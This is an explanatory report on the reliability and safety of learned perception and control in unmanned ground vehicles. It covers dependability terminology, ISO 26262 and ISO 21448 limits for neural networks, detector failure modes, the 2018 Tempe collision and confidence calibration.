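# Reliability and failure-free operation of learned perception and control in unmanned ground vehicles

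## What reliability, safety and failure-free operation mean for a driverless vehicle

Unmanned ground vehicles are land vehicles without a driver on board, such as robotaxis, driverless lorries, haul trucks in open-pit mines, delivery robots and military carriers. Remote operators steer some of them. The rest drive themselves, nearly always using neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, so no engineer writes the rule that the network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

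Engineers have measured the reliability of relays, brakes and engine controllers for decades, using precisely defined terms. Most of these terms also apply to driverless vehicles. But to use them, engineers must specify the required function, the operating conditions and the unit of use, which is much harder for a machine that has to interpret a street than for a relay.

### From sensor to brake

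In *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) divide the software of a vehicle with lidar (a scanner that measures distance by laser) into six modules. The first processes the raw sensor data. Perception then finds, classifies and tracks objects, lanes and road signs, while localization works out where the vehicle is and which way it points. Prediction estimates what nearby pedestrians, cyclists and cars will do next, planning generates a path that avoids them, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Every module must produce its output by a deadline, since a correct output that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one.

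Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, draw a similar chain as a loop, since the vehicle observes the result of each action and starts again. In the typical design they describe, learned software fuses camera, lidar, radar, satellite-positioning, inertial and map inputs into one picture of the scene, detects objects and traffic lights, predicts motion and proposes trajectories. A parallel channel checks those outputs and can switch to a fallback. Conventional control code commonly handles the final step, tracking the chosen trajectory.

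A modular system passes a list of objects from perception to planning. An engineer can inspect this list and set requirements for it, such as reporting every pedestrian within 50 metres. In an end-to-end system, one network maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and braking commands, and training adjusts the whole network at once. The intermediate values in a pure end-to-end network have no assigned meaning, so the engineer has to judge the final trajectory. Some networks are hybrids that learn end to end but also output objects and lanes for inspection.

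### Fault, error, failure

Suppose a knock against a kerb turns a camera bracket by one degree. The vehicle's software now places a cyclist 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to one side of his true position, and the vehicle passes too close to him. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define the standard terms for these three stages. The misaligned bracket is the fault, which causes the error. The error is the cyclist's wrong position in the software, an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure. The close pass is the failure, an event in which the delivered service departs from the correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, if the software misplaces a parked car on the far side of a wide road because of the same bracket, the planned path may not change.

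The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which maintains the international vocabulary of dependability, orders these terms differently. Electropedia, the online edition of that vocabulary, defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required, an event that results in a fault. It defines a fault as the inability to perform as required because of an internal state, which may result from a deficiency in specification or design (*fault*, 2015). An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true or specified one (*error*, 2024).

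The IEC order suits a relay, which burns out (failure) and then stays burnt out until someone replaces it (fault). It suits a neural network less well, because a network can miss a cyclist for half a second and then detect him again without anything being broken at any point. Electropedia's entry for *failure* (2020), from another part of the vocabulary, carries a note that its definition does not apply to items consisting of software only. From here on, this report uses the three words as Avižienis and colleagues defined them.

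### Reliability, availability and the Russian "failure-free operation"

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Electropedia defines availability as the ability to be in a state to perform as required, so it depends on repair and support as well as on how often failures occur. A robotaxi that fails every 100 hours and recovers in six minutes is available about 99.9% of the time. So is one that fails every 10,000 hours and then spends ten hours in the workshop, though the first fails a hundred times as often. Dependability is the umbrella term for these properties, and Electropedia notes that it includes safety only in some cases.

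"Failure-free operation" is often used to translate the Russian engineering term безотказность (*bezotkaznost*), which means the same property as "reliability". GOST 27.002, published as *Надежность в технике* (2015) by the Межгосударственный совет по стандартизации, метрологии и сертификации (the Interstate Council for Standardization, Metrology and Certification), defines безотказность as the property of continuously keeping the ability to perform required functions for some time or amount of use, in given modes and conditions, and gives "reliability" as the English equivalent. Dictionaries also translate the better-known word надежность (*nadezhnost*) as "reliability", but GOST 27.002 pairs it with "dependability". The standard uses сбой (*sboi*) for a failure that clears itself or needs only a slight intervention by the operator. This describes fairly well a perception system that loses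 a cyclist for half a second and then detects them again.

Neither vocabulary treats freedom from failure as a guarantee. Both attach a probability to it.

### The formula and its assumption

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) as a measure is R(t), the probability that an item performs as required from the start of use until time t. To calculate it one needs the failure rate, λ. If an item is still working at a given moment, its chance of failing within the next short interval dt is λ·dt. R therefore shrinks by λ·R·dt over that interval, and if λ stays constant the solution is

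R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time to failure is then 1/λ. For a vehicle that returns to service as good as before, 1/λ is also the mean time between failures.

At one failure per 10,000 hours, λt for a 1,000-hour run is 0.1, so the vehicle has about a 90% chance of completing the run without a failure (exp(−0.1) = 0.905). Its chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure is only 37%, so the mean time between failures is a poor guide to how long one vehicle will probably run. If 100 such vehicles each drive 1,000 hours, their operator should expect ten failures, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

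GOST 27.002 also has a measure for the operating time that corresponds to a chosen probability of failure-free operation. With the same failure rate, an operator can claim failure-free operation with 99% probability for about 100 hours, and with 99.9% probability for about 10 hours.

All of this assumes a constant λ, which is tolerable for electronics in the middle of their life, before wear sets in. A neural network does not wear out, and its failures are mostly systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause, recurs under the same conditions, and can be removed only by changing the design or procedure. The randomness comes from traffic and weather, so for a learned component λ largely expresses how often they present inputs that the network handles badly.

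A hypothetical vehicle fails on average once per 20,000 hours in dry weather and once per 1,000 hours in heavy rain. In a city where it rains heavily 5% of the time, it would average about one failure per 10,000 hours, while the same vehicle in a city with heavy rain 20% of the time would average about one per 4,200 hours.

### The operational design domain

A reliability figure for a driverless vehicle therefore needs to come with a written description of the conditions it applies to. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer designed the automated driving system. That system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. The ODD also figures in the industry's scale of driving automation, which is published by SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from 0 to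 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving inside its ODD. If it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without relying on a human to take over. Level 5 would remove the limits of the ODD. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat and a fixed service area is Level 4.

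An ODD can still be too coarse for statistics. Salako and Muhammad attach their example figures to a much narrower "operational slice", which covers one software version driving at a signalized urban intersection in dry daytime conditions at 10 to 15 metres per second. Records from a different speed band belong to a different slice.

A vehicle's required function also changes when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. If a vehicle whose ODD excludes fog encounters fog, it must stop safely instead of finishing the trip. Under Electropedia's entry for *up state* (2015), an item can be up for some functions and down for others at the same time, so a vehicle that can no longer carry its passenger home may still be fully able to pull over.

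### Failures per what?

The IEC definition of reliability allows any clearly specified unit, such as hours, operating cycles or distance. For a vehicle that relies on many neural networks, the choice of unit can greatly change how reliable the vehicle appears.

Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with a made-up record of a safety monitor, a component that either allows a proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor gets four of 50,000 decisions wrong, an accuracy of 99.992%. If it decides ten times a second, it makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes and errs nearly three times an hour. To err only once in 10,000 hours, it would have to get only one decision in 360 million wrong.

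Even with that conversion, one can infer little about the vehicle, because ten wrong outputs in one second may all concern one pedestrian, and some wrong outputs do not affect the vehicle's motion. Salako and Muhammad treat successive decisions as independent in their calculations, but grant that this is "only approximate, at best".

Converting a failure rate per hour into a rate per mile requires the vehicle's average speed. One failure per 10,000 hours is one per 100,000 miles for a shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour and one per 600,000 miles for a lorry that averages 60. Crash statistics for human drivers are usually given per mile, so an hourly failure rate must be converted before it can be compared with them.

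A count of failures per encounter often describes the network's performance most closely. If the network misses one piece of tyre debris in 1,000, the vehicle meets an undetected piece once in 100,000 hours on a route with one piece every 100 hours, but once in 1,000 hours on a motorway with one piece every hour.

### What counts as a failure

The glossary entry for failure in the engineering handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* includes the remark "Meaningless without performance spec". A brake can be specified by the distance within which it must stop the vehicle from a given speed. "Detect pedestrians" is less precise because it doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of her a parked van may hide, how many consecutive misses count as a failure, or whether a person in a carnival costume counts as a pedestrian.

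A monitor can be judged by consequences instead of labels. Salako and Muhammad state a safety condition beforehand, and the monitor should intervene exactly when continuing would violate it. In their sample record, the monitor intervenes when an object is 22.4 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 7.3 metres per second, which counts as a false alarm. At 20.9 metres and the same closing speed, it lets the vehicle continue, which counts as a miss. A slightly stricter safety condition could turn the false alarm into a correct intervention. Unlike a brake test, this method also requires knowing what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked. Nobody can observe that once it has braked, so the assessor must simulate it, and the verdict then depends partly on the simulator.

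According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail because its service does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second case leads to the idea of a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though every part works as built. For example, a network trained on images of people standing and walking might not detect a person lying on a dark road, even though the camera and computer work correctly and the network's parameters are exactly as training left them. Carmakers handle malfunctions under the standard ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

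The border between fault and insufficiency is blurred. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error, which is broad enough to include a gap in the training data. In practice, the label seems to depend a good deal on whether a written requirement covered the case, such as detecting people who are lying down.

### Safe but unreliable, reliable but unsafe

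Electropedia's *safety* (2013) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe vehicle can still carry some risk. Safety concerns harm, whereas reliability concerns performing the required function, and a vehicle can have either without the other.

If a robotaxi stops whenever its confidence in what lies ahead drops below a threshold, and this happens every 20 hours on average, it has a 61% chance of completing a ten-hour day without an unplanned stop. It is unreliable as a taxi, but it may still be very safe, provided that stopping is harmless where it stops. A vehicle that halts on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a hazard.

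A vehicle may complete every trip yet be unable to recognise a person lying in the road. If it meets such a person once in 50,000 hours on average, it has an 82% chance of driving 10,000 hours without the weakness showing. Its record against the requirement "complete the trip" would be perfect throughout, even though the weakness was present from the start. GOST 27.002 allows for such a case in a note that a hazardous state can arise during operation as well as from a failure.

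Safety and reliability also conflict within a single component. Lowering the threshold at which a monitor intervenes reduces missed hazards but causes more needless stops. In Salako and Muhammad's made-up record, the four wrong decisions are two false alarms and two misses. A log that records each of them only as "failure" does not distinguish a false alarm, which might annoy a passenger, from a miss, which might injure a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who work from such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data conservatively.

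## Why the methods for conventional control software fall short

Cruise control, a simple piece of conventional vehicle software, compares the vehicle's speed with a set speed and requests more or less acceleration to reduce the difference. To show that such a controller is safe, carmakers follow an established routine that starts with written requirements and ends with tests and mathematical analysis. When engineers apply this routine to a neural network that detects pedestrians, some steps work as before, while others give much weaker evidence or none.

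### A speed controller, from requirement to stability analysis

Engineers begin by writing down what the controller must do. It might have to hold the set speed to within 2 km/h on slopes of up to 6%, never request more than 2 m/s² of acceleration, and switch off within 0.1 seconds of the driver touching the brake. A tester can measure every quantity in these requirements.

In the hazard analysis, engineers work out how a malfunction could hurt someone. In one method, the hazard and operability study, they consider what would happen if the vehicle performed each function too much, too little, in reverse, or at the wrong time. Researchers for NHTSA (2018), the US road-safety regulator, applied this and two other methods to a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. They derived five safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements.

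ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, rates each hazardous event by three factors. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (everyday driving). Controllability runs from C1 (the driver or others can easily prevent the harm) to C3 (preventing it is difficult or impossible). The standard uses a lookup table to convert these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unwanted acceleration in traffic might rate S3, E4 and C2 if a driver can brake, which makes it ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same event is ASIL D.

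The ASIL determines how rigorous the remaining work must be. Developers divide the code into small units, and reviewers read each unit against the requirement it implements. Testers check every requirement and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Suppose one line switches the controller off if the driver brakes or the speed sensor fails. Two tests are enough to exercise both outcomes. A stricter measure, which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only the brake applied, and one with only the sensor failed. If the tests for the requirements leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

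Stability analysis shows that the controller settles at the set speed instead of swinging around it. Let e be the set speed minus the actual speed. A common controller requests an acceleration of Kp·e plus Ki times the accumulated error, where Kp and Ki are constants that the engineer chooses. If the vehicle delivers exactly that acceleration, the error follows the equation

e″ + Kp·e′ + Ki·e = 0,

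and it always decays to zero when Kp and Ki are positive. This covers every starting error at once, which no number of test drives could do. A real engine reaches the requested acceleration gradually, with some time constant τ, and the condition then becomes Kp > τ·Ki. With Kp = 0.5 per second and Ki = 0.06 per second squared, the loop is stable for any τ below 8.3 seconds. Engineers can measure τ on a test track. The proof is only as good as the model, of course, and it does not hold on ice if the wheels spin.

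### The hourly failure targets are for hardware

Unlike code, the chip that runs it can wear out. Engineers cannot eliminate random hardware faults, because all electronics fail eventually (Texas Instruments, 2020). ISO 26262 therefore sets numerical targets for hardware. The best known limits the "probabilistic metric for random hardware failures", which *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) describes as a calculated estimate of how often such failures will cause a hazard. Engineers often state it in FIT, or failures per billion hours.

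Infineon, another chipmaker, reproduces the targets from the 2018 edition, which match those that Texas Instruments lists. The limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for ASIL D, or one failure per 100 million hours, and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018) requires numerical targets for ASIL C and D but only recommends them for B. The standard also allows another method, in which engineers evaluate each possible cause separately.

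ASIL D also sets two targets for the safeguards in the hardware. Faults that can violate the safety goal on their own may account for at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate. Of the remainder, at most 10% may come from faults that could stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. If the safety-related parts of a controller have a combined failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the 1% allowance is 10 FIT, which would use up the whole hourly limit.

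None of these numbers applies to software. ISO notes that the standard's hardware part contains quantitative evaluations "in contrast to the software development sub-phases". For software, the ASIL determines which development methods the standard recommends and how strongly. A pedestrian detector developed to ASIL D therefore comes with no claim that it fails less than once per 100 million hours, because that limit applies only to the electronics it runs on.

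Ranjbar and colleagues list ISO 26262 requirements in a table as probabilities of failure per hour, without noting that they apply only to hardware. Two of the four values also differ from the standard.

| ASIL | Random hardware failures per hour, ISO 26262-5:2018 | In FIT | Value given by Ranjbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ | below 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
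| B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | below 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A | no target | no target | 10⁻⁵ |

Their value for ASIL B is ten times too lenient. ISO lists Part 5 as to be revised, so the official values may change.

### A pedestrian detector through the same steps

Hazard analysis carries over to a learned detector almost unchanged. A vehicle that misses a pedestrian may hit her, whether its detector was learned or hand-coded. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied the ISO 26262 ratings to five weaknesses of neural networks in camera perception. They gave misclassification of manipulated images a controllability rating of C3 because a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to take over. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, but engineers also rely largely on judgement when they rate conventional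 controllers.

Engineers can trace a top-level goal such as "detect pedestrians" to the hazard, but ISO 26262 also assumes that they can refine the goal until each unit has a complete specification against which to check the code. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that this may be impossible in principle for perception, because rules only partly capture a human category such as "pedestrian" and people also need examples to learn it. Developers of a network therefore supply a training set in place of a specification, but a training set is always incomplete. For instance, it may not determine what the network should output for a man half hidden by the mattress he is carrying.

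Partial rules can still help. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, which would let the software discard a "pedestrian" the height of a lamp post. Such a rule can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the network has missed.

Code review fails more completely. A reviewer can see that a conventional program compares the speed with the wrong limit. In a network, the equivalent information is spread over millions of weights, and a reviewer who finds a weight of 0.137 cannot tell whether it should have been 0.142. She can still review the training program, the choice of images and the labels.

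Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that tests execute, is easy to achieve for a neural network but nearly worthless. A typical image network applies the same sequence of multiplications and additions to every picture, so a tester could reach nearly 100% coverage with one photograph of an empty road, without testing the network on any pedestrians. Testers can instead count how many of the network's units become active, but those units do not correspond to written requirements, so testers can't use the count to find which required behaviours they have yet to test.

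Tests on labelled images remain useful as the main source of evidence about a detector, but dangerous cases are often rare in the data. If a test set of 10,000 pedestrians includes three people lying in the road, a network can miss all three and still detect 99.97% of the pedestrians.

Retraining a network weakens the evidence from earlier tests. When a programmer changes one unit of a speed controller, reviewers can trace which other units depend on it and concentrate their tests there, but retraining can change any of a network's weights. Salay and colleagues note that training may produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. If version 1 of a detector misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and version 2 misses 80, version 2 may have fixed 50 of the old misses and added 30 new ones. The totals would not show that there were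 new misses, or whether most of them were children.

Salay and colleagues also counted how many of the standard's software techniques still apply to learned components. The 2011 edition, which they used, lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units. About 40% of the unit techniques do not apply at all. Some of the others, such as testing at boundary values, apply directly, and some apply after adaptation. The 40% is a crude measure because it gives a rule against reusing variable names, which can be dropped without harm, the same weight as far more important techniques. Their more worrying finding is that most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply directly belong to the lower ASILs.

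ISO 26262 allows developers to replace a listed method with another if they can justify the choice, so it does not forbid neural networks. But it is hard to find a replacement for code review that gives similar confidence. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which goes through the standard's software part requirement by requirement, traces the mismatch to the assumption that people would create software by programming it.

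All of this assumes that engineers can assess a separate pedestrian detector. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering or a trajectory, has no such unit. Engineers may find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians, but slightly different training data could rearrange it. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs and accept learning only within individual units of a programmed architecture.

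### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 does not cover functional insufficiencies, such as when a detector misses a woman in dark clothes because the sun is low behind her. These fall under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for this standard emerged while experts were revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

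The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. For a pedestrian detector, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crossing in daylight, whom the network detects reliably | Area 2: a pedestrian against low sun, whom the network often misses in tests |
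| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual costume that nobody has tested but the network would handle | Area 3: a combination that nobody has considered and the network would miss |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. Finding a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the problem moves it from area 2 to area 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian emergency-braking system, describes the process. Developers write the requirements and analyse the risks. If the system's response to some triggering condition, such as low sun, is unacceptable, they modify the function and update the requirements. They might add a radar, retrain the network, or exclude driving into low sun from the operational design domain. They then verify that the system meets its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios, and look for evidence that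 the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

"Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. Some accounts blur this. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) describes a lane-keeping system that works when markings are clear but may fail in an "unknown hazard area" where snow covers them. A developer who has listed snow-covered markings knows about them, so they belong in area 2. Similarly, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown area, although a developer may know that the training set contains no snow.

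The classification matters because each hazardous area needs different work. Developers can build tests for area 2, but they cannot list the contents of area 3 and can only use driving and simulation to estimate the remaining risk. Retraining also makes the boundaries less stable, because a scenario that version 1 handled safely may become hazardous in version 2, and developers will not know until they rerun the test.

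ISO 21448 gives developers a process for handling functional insufficiencies, but it doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian or provide a way to interpret a neural network's weights. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither this standard nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although the preliminary version of ISO 21448 did refer to functions that use machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 address learned components more directly.

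### What belongs to learning and what to the open road

Conventional software is less orderly than the cruise-control example suggests. It also has systematic faults, such as a sign error that matters only when the car rolls backwards, and testers cannot try every input. A controller that reads three 16-bit numbers has about 281 trillion input combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about nine years, even without counting the different values the controller may hold in memory. Engineers manage with far fewer tests because they can read the code and see that it treats whole ranges of inputs the same way.

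Hand-written rules were never a good alternative for perception on open roads either. By the mid-2000s, leading pedestrian detectors already combined hand-designed image features with a classifier trained on examples. Reviewers could read a detector made only of rules and measure its coverage meaningfully, but its programmers would still lack a complete definition of a pedestrian and still face rare scenes, changing streets and unknown hazardous scenarios. It would probably also miss more people. Once it had accumulated thousands of special cases, a new rule could break old ones, so being able to read the code would help reviewers less.

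The opposite case is a small network that replaces the cruise-control formula and reads only the speed, the set speed and the slope. Nobody can review its weights as code, and retraining may change its output for any input. But its requirements can be as complete as those for the formula, and after every retraining testers can run all eight million combinations of 200 values per input. For networks this small, engineers can sometimes also prove limits on the output.

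Opaque weights and unpredictable retraining therefore come from learning, while the lack of a complete specification and the endless supply of unfamiliar scenes come from the open environment and affect any software that has to interpret it. Even lane centring, a long-established driver-assistance function, depends on recognising the lane. Researchers at the US institute that produced the ISO 26262 study of lane centring later studied lane centring and lane changing under SOTIF (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*).

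Mirzarazi and colleagues offer another explanation, that both ISO standards suit deterministic systems but not random ("stochastic") ones. This seems only partly right. Once its weights are fixed after training, a typical detector gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Chance does affect which network training produces and which scenes the vehicle meets.

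A pedestrian detector is hard to verify both because it is learned and because it must work on the road. The number of possible colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 15 million digits, so testers can only sample a tiny fraction of them. Testers can read a speed controller's code to judge how it will behave on inputs they have not tried, but they mostly cannot do this with a network of millions of weights.

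## How learned perception fails

Engineers who cannot predict a detector's behaviour from its weights have to study its errors. A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, or give an object the wrong class or position. The software that tracks objects over time can also lose one that the detector found.

### From sensor signal to tracked object

A robotaxi's sensors may pick up little of a pedestrian in a dark coat who steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead at night. If the taxi's lidar has beams 1.3 degrees apart vertically and takes a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally, only about four laser pulses hit her, compared with about 17 at 25 metres. A camera that resolves 32 pixels per degree shows her about 62 pixels tall at 50 metres, but in poor light those pixels may barely differ from the background. Later stages of processing cannot recover what the sensors did not pick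 up, although the data will improve as the taxi gets closer.

The detector, a neural network, turns the sensor data into a list of candidate objects. Each has a box that gives its position and size, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then drops every candidate whose score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a woman scores 0.4, the vehicle misses her even though the network detected her. A threshold of 0.3 would keep her, but it would also let through more false detections, such as a cyclist printed on the side of a bus or a cloud of exhaust that reflects the laser. The same code usually treats heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates and keeps only one, so it may delete the box for a child walking close beside her.

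Misclassification matters mainly because later software uses the class to predict motion. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the cyclist will arrive sooner than the planner predicts. Cameras are particularly prone to misplacing objects because they do not measure distance directly. A network that estimated distance from apparent height alone and treated a 1.2-metre child as a 1.75-metre adult would place the child at 29 metres when the true distance was 20 metres. Real networks also use other cues, such as where the feet touch the road. Delay also causes position errors, since a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres while it waits 0.2 seconds for a correct bounding box.

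A tracker links the boxes that the detector draws around objects in successive frames (camera images or lidar sweeps). It predicts where each known object should be next, matches that prediction to a nearby box, and estimates the object's speed. If two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart are each wrong by 0.2 metres in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 4 metres per second, almost three times walking pace. Trackers therefore combine many frames, and the speed estimate is unreliable for an object that has been tracked for only a few. If the detector misses a pedestrian for several frames, the tracker may drop her and start a new track when she reappears, with no record of how she was moving.

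### The Tempe collision

The loss of tracking history contributed to the death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk, when one of Uber's automated test cars hit her at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. Radar first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away.

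| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
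| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, so it repeatedly predicted that the woman would travel alongside the car. It did not predict that she would be even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so continuously, it might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, although its rules did not assign a destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

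About 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment could still have prevented the collision if the brakes had responded at once.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The system then began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash.

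The backup was a human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its "inadequate safety culture". Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track history after reclassification and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when braking cannot prevent the collision. Both changes were to the rules around the classifier. Repeated reclassification is much less dangerous if the tracker keeps the record of the object moving towards the car's lane.

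### Rare scenes, shifted data and wrong labels

Many perception errors come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 in the training images uses a wheelchair, and one image in 500 shows falling snow. If the two are unrelated, a set with a million pedestrians contains about one wheelchair user in snow. A set ten times as large would contain about ten, and would still leave out most combinations of three or four uncommon conditions.

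Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use. It can also affect the perception of ordinary objects. The public dataset nuScenes, which researchers use to train and test many detectors, consists of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore (*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, 2025). A detector trained only on these scenes has no examples of Cairo's traffic or Oslo's winter streets. Weather and darkness change how familiar objects look, and new products such as electric scooters add unfamiliar ones.

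Changing the sensor setup can shift the data even on a familiar street. Suppose a network has learned to estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the road, using a camera mounted 1.5 metres up. If engineers raise the camera to 2.5 metres without retraining the network or correcting for the change, it will estimate that an object 25 metres away is only 15 metres away. The reverse change is more dangerous because it makes objects seem farther away than they are.

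Networks can also learn a shortcut that works only on the training data. *Playing it safe with machine learning*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that tells polar bears from grizzlies by the amount of snow in the picture. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on pavements and zebra crossings, and a test set from the same streets would not reveal it.

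People or software must label the objects in each training image, and both make mistakes. If they miss a cyclist, the network learns to treat those pixels as background. Wrong labels in the test set also limit what the test can measure. If annotators overlooked 1% of the pedestrians, a detector that finds every pedestrian will appear to produce false alarms, while one that misses exactly the overlooked pedestrians will get a perfect score. Labelling errors are a particular concern when developers use an earlier network to label images, because the objects it misses can then go unlabelled in both the training set and the test set.

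Attackers can deliberately cause errors by placing a pattern in the scene that makes a network misread an object, or by slipping manipulated images into the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the risk from both as high, though they considered physical attacks harder to carry out because the attacker has to get near the road or vehicle. They also suggest that vulnerability to manipulation may come partly from how networks work, rather than from poor data or training. More images of snow will probably improve detection in snow, but it's much less clear that more data alone will remove this vulnerability.

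### Confidence scores and calibration

An error does less harm if the network gives it a low score, because the planner can slow down or wait for another frame. Unfortunately, networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Fraunhofer IKS traces this partly to the softmax function, the final step in many classifiers, which turns the raw score z for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

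A classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, might give a clear photograph of a cat raw scores of 13 for cat and 10 for dog, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of a cat. An elephant, Fraunhofer's example of an unknown object, provides weak evidence for either class, so the raw scores might be 1 and −2. Softmax still gives a 95% probability of a cat, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

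Many object detectors score each class separately, so they can reject every class rather than having to choose one. An overturned trailer may still resemble a known class closely enough to get a high score, or resemble none and go unreported. Pavlitska and colleagues note that networks can also be confident about physically implausible objects, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain the object it reports. To measure this, testers sort N boxes into M groups with similar scores. Group m has n_m boxes, an average score conf_m and a share of correct boxes acc_m. The expected calibration error is

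ECE = Σₘ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes. One group of 800 has an average score of 0.95, and 92% of its boxes are correct. The other 200 have an average score of 0.60, and half are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, which is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

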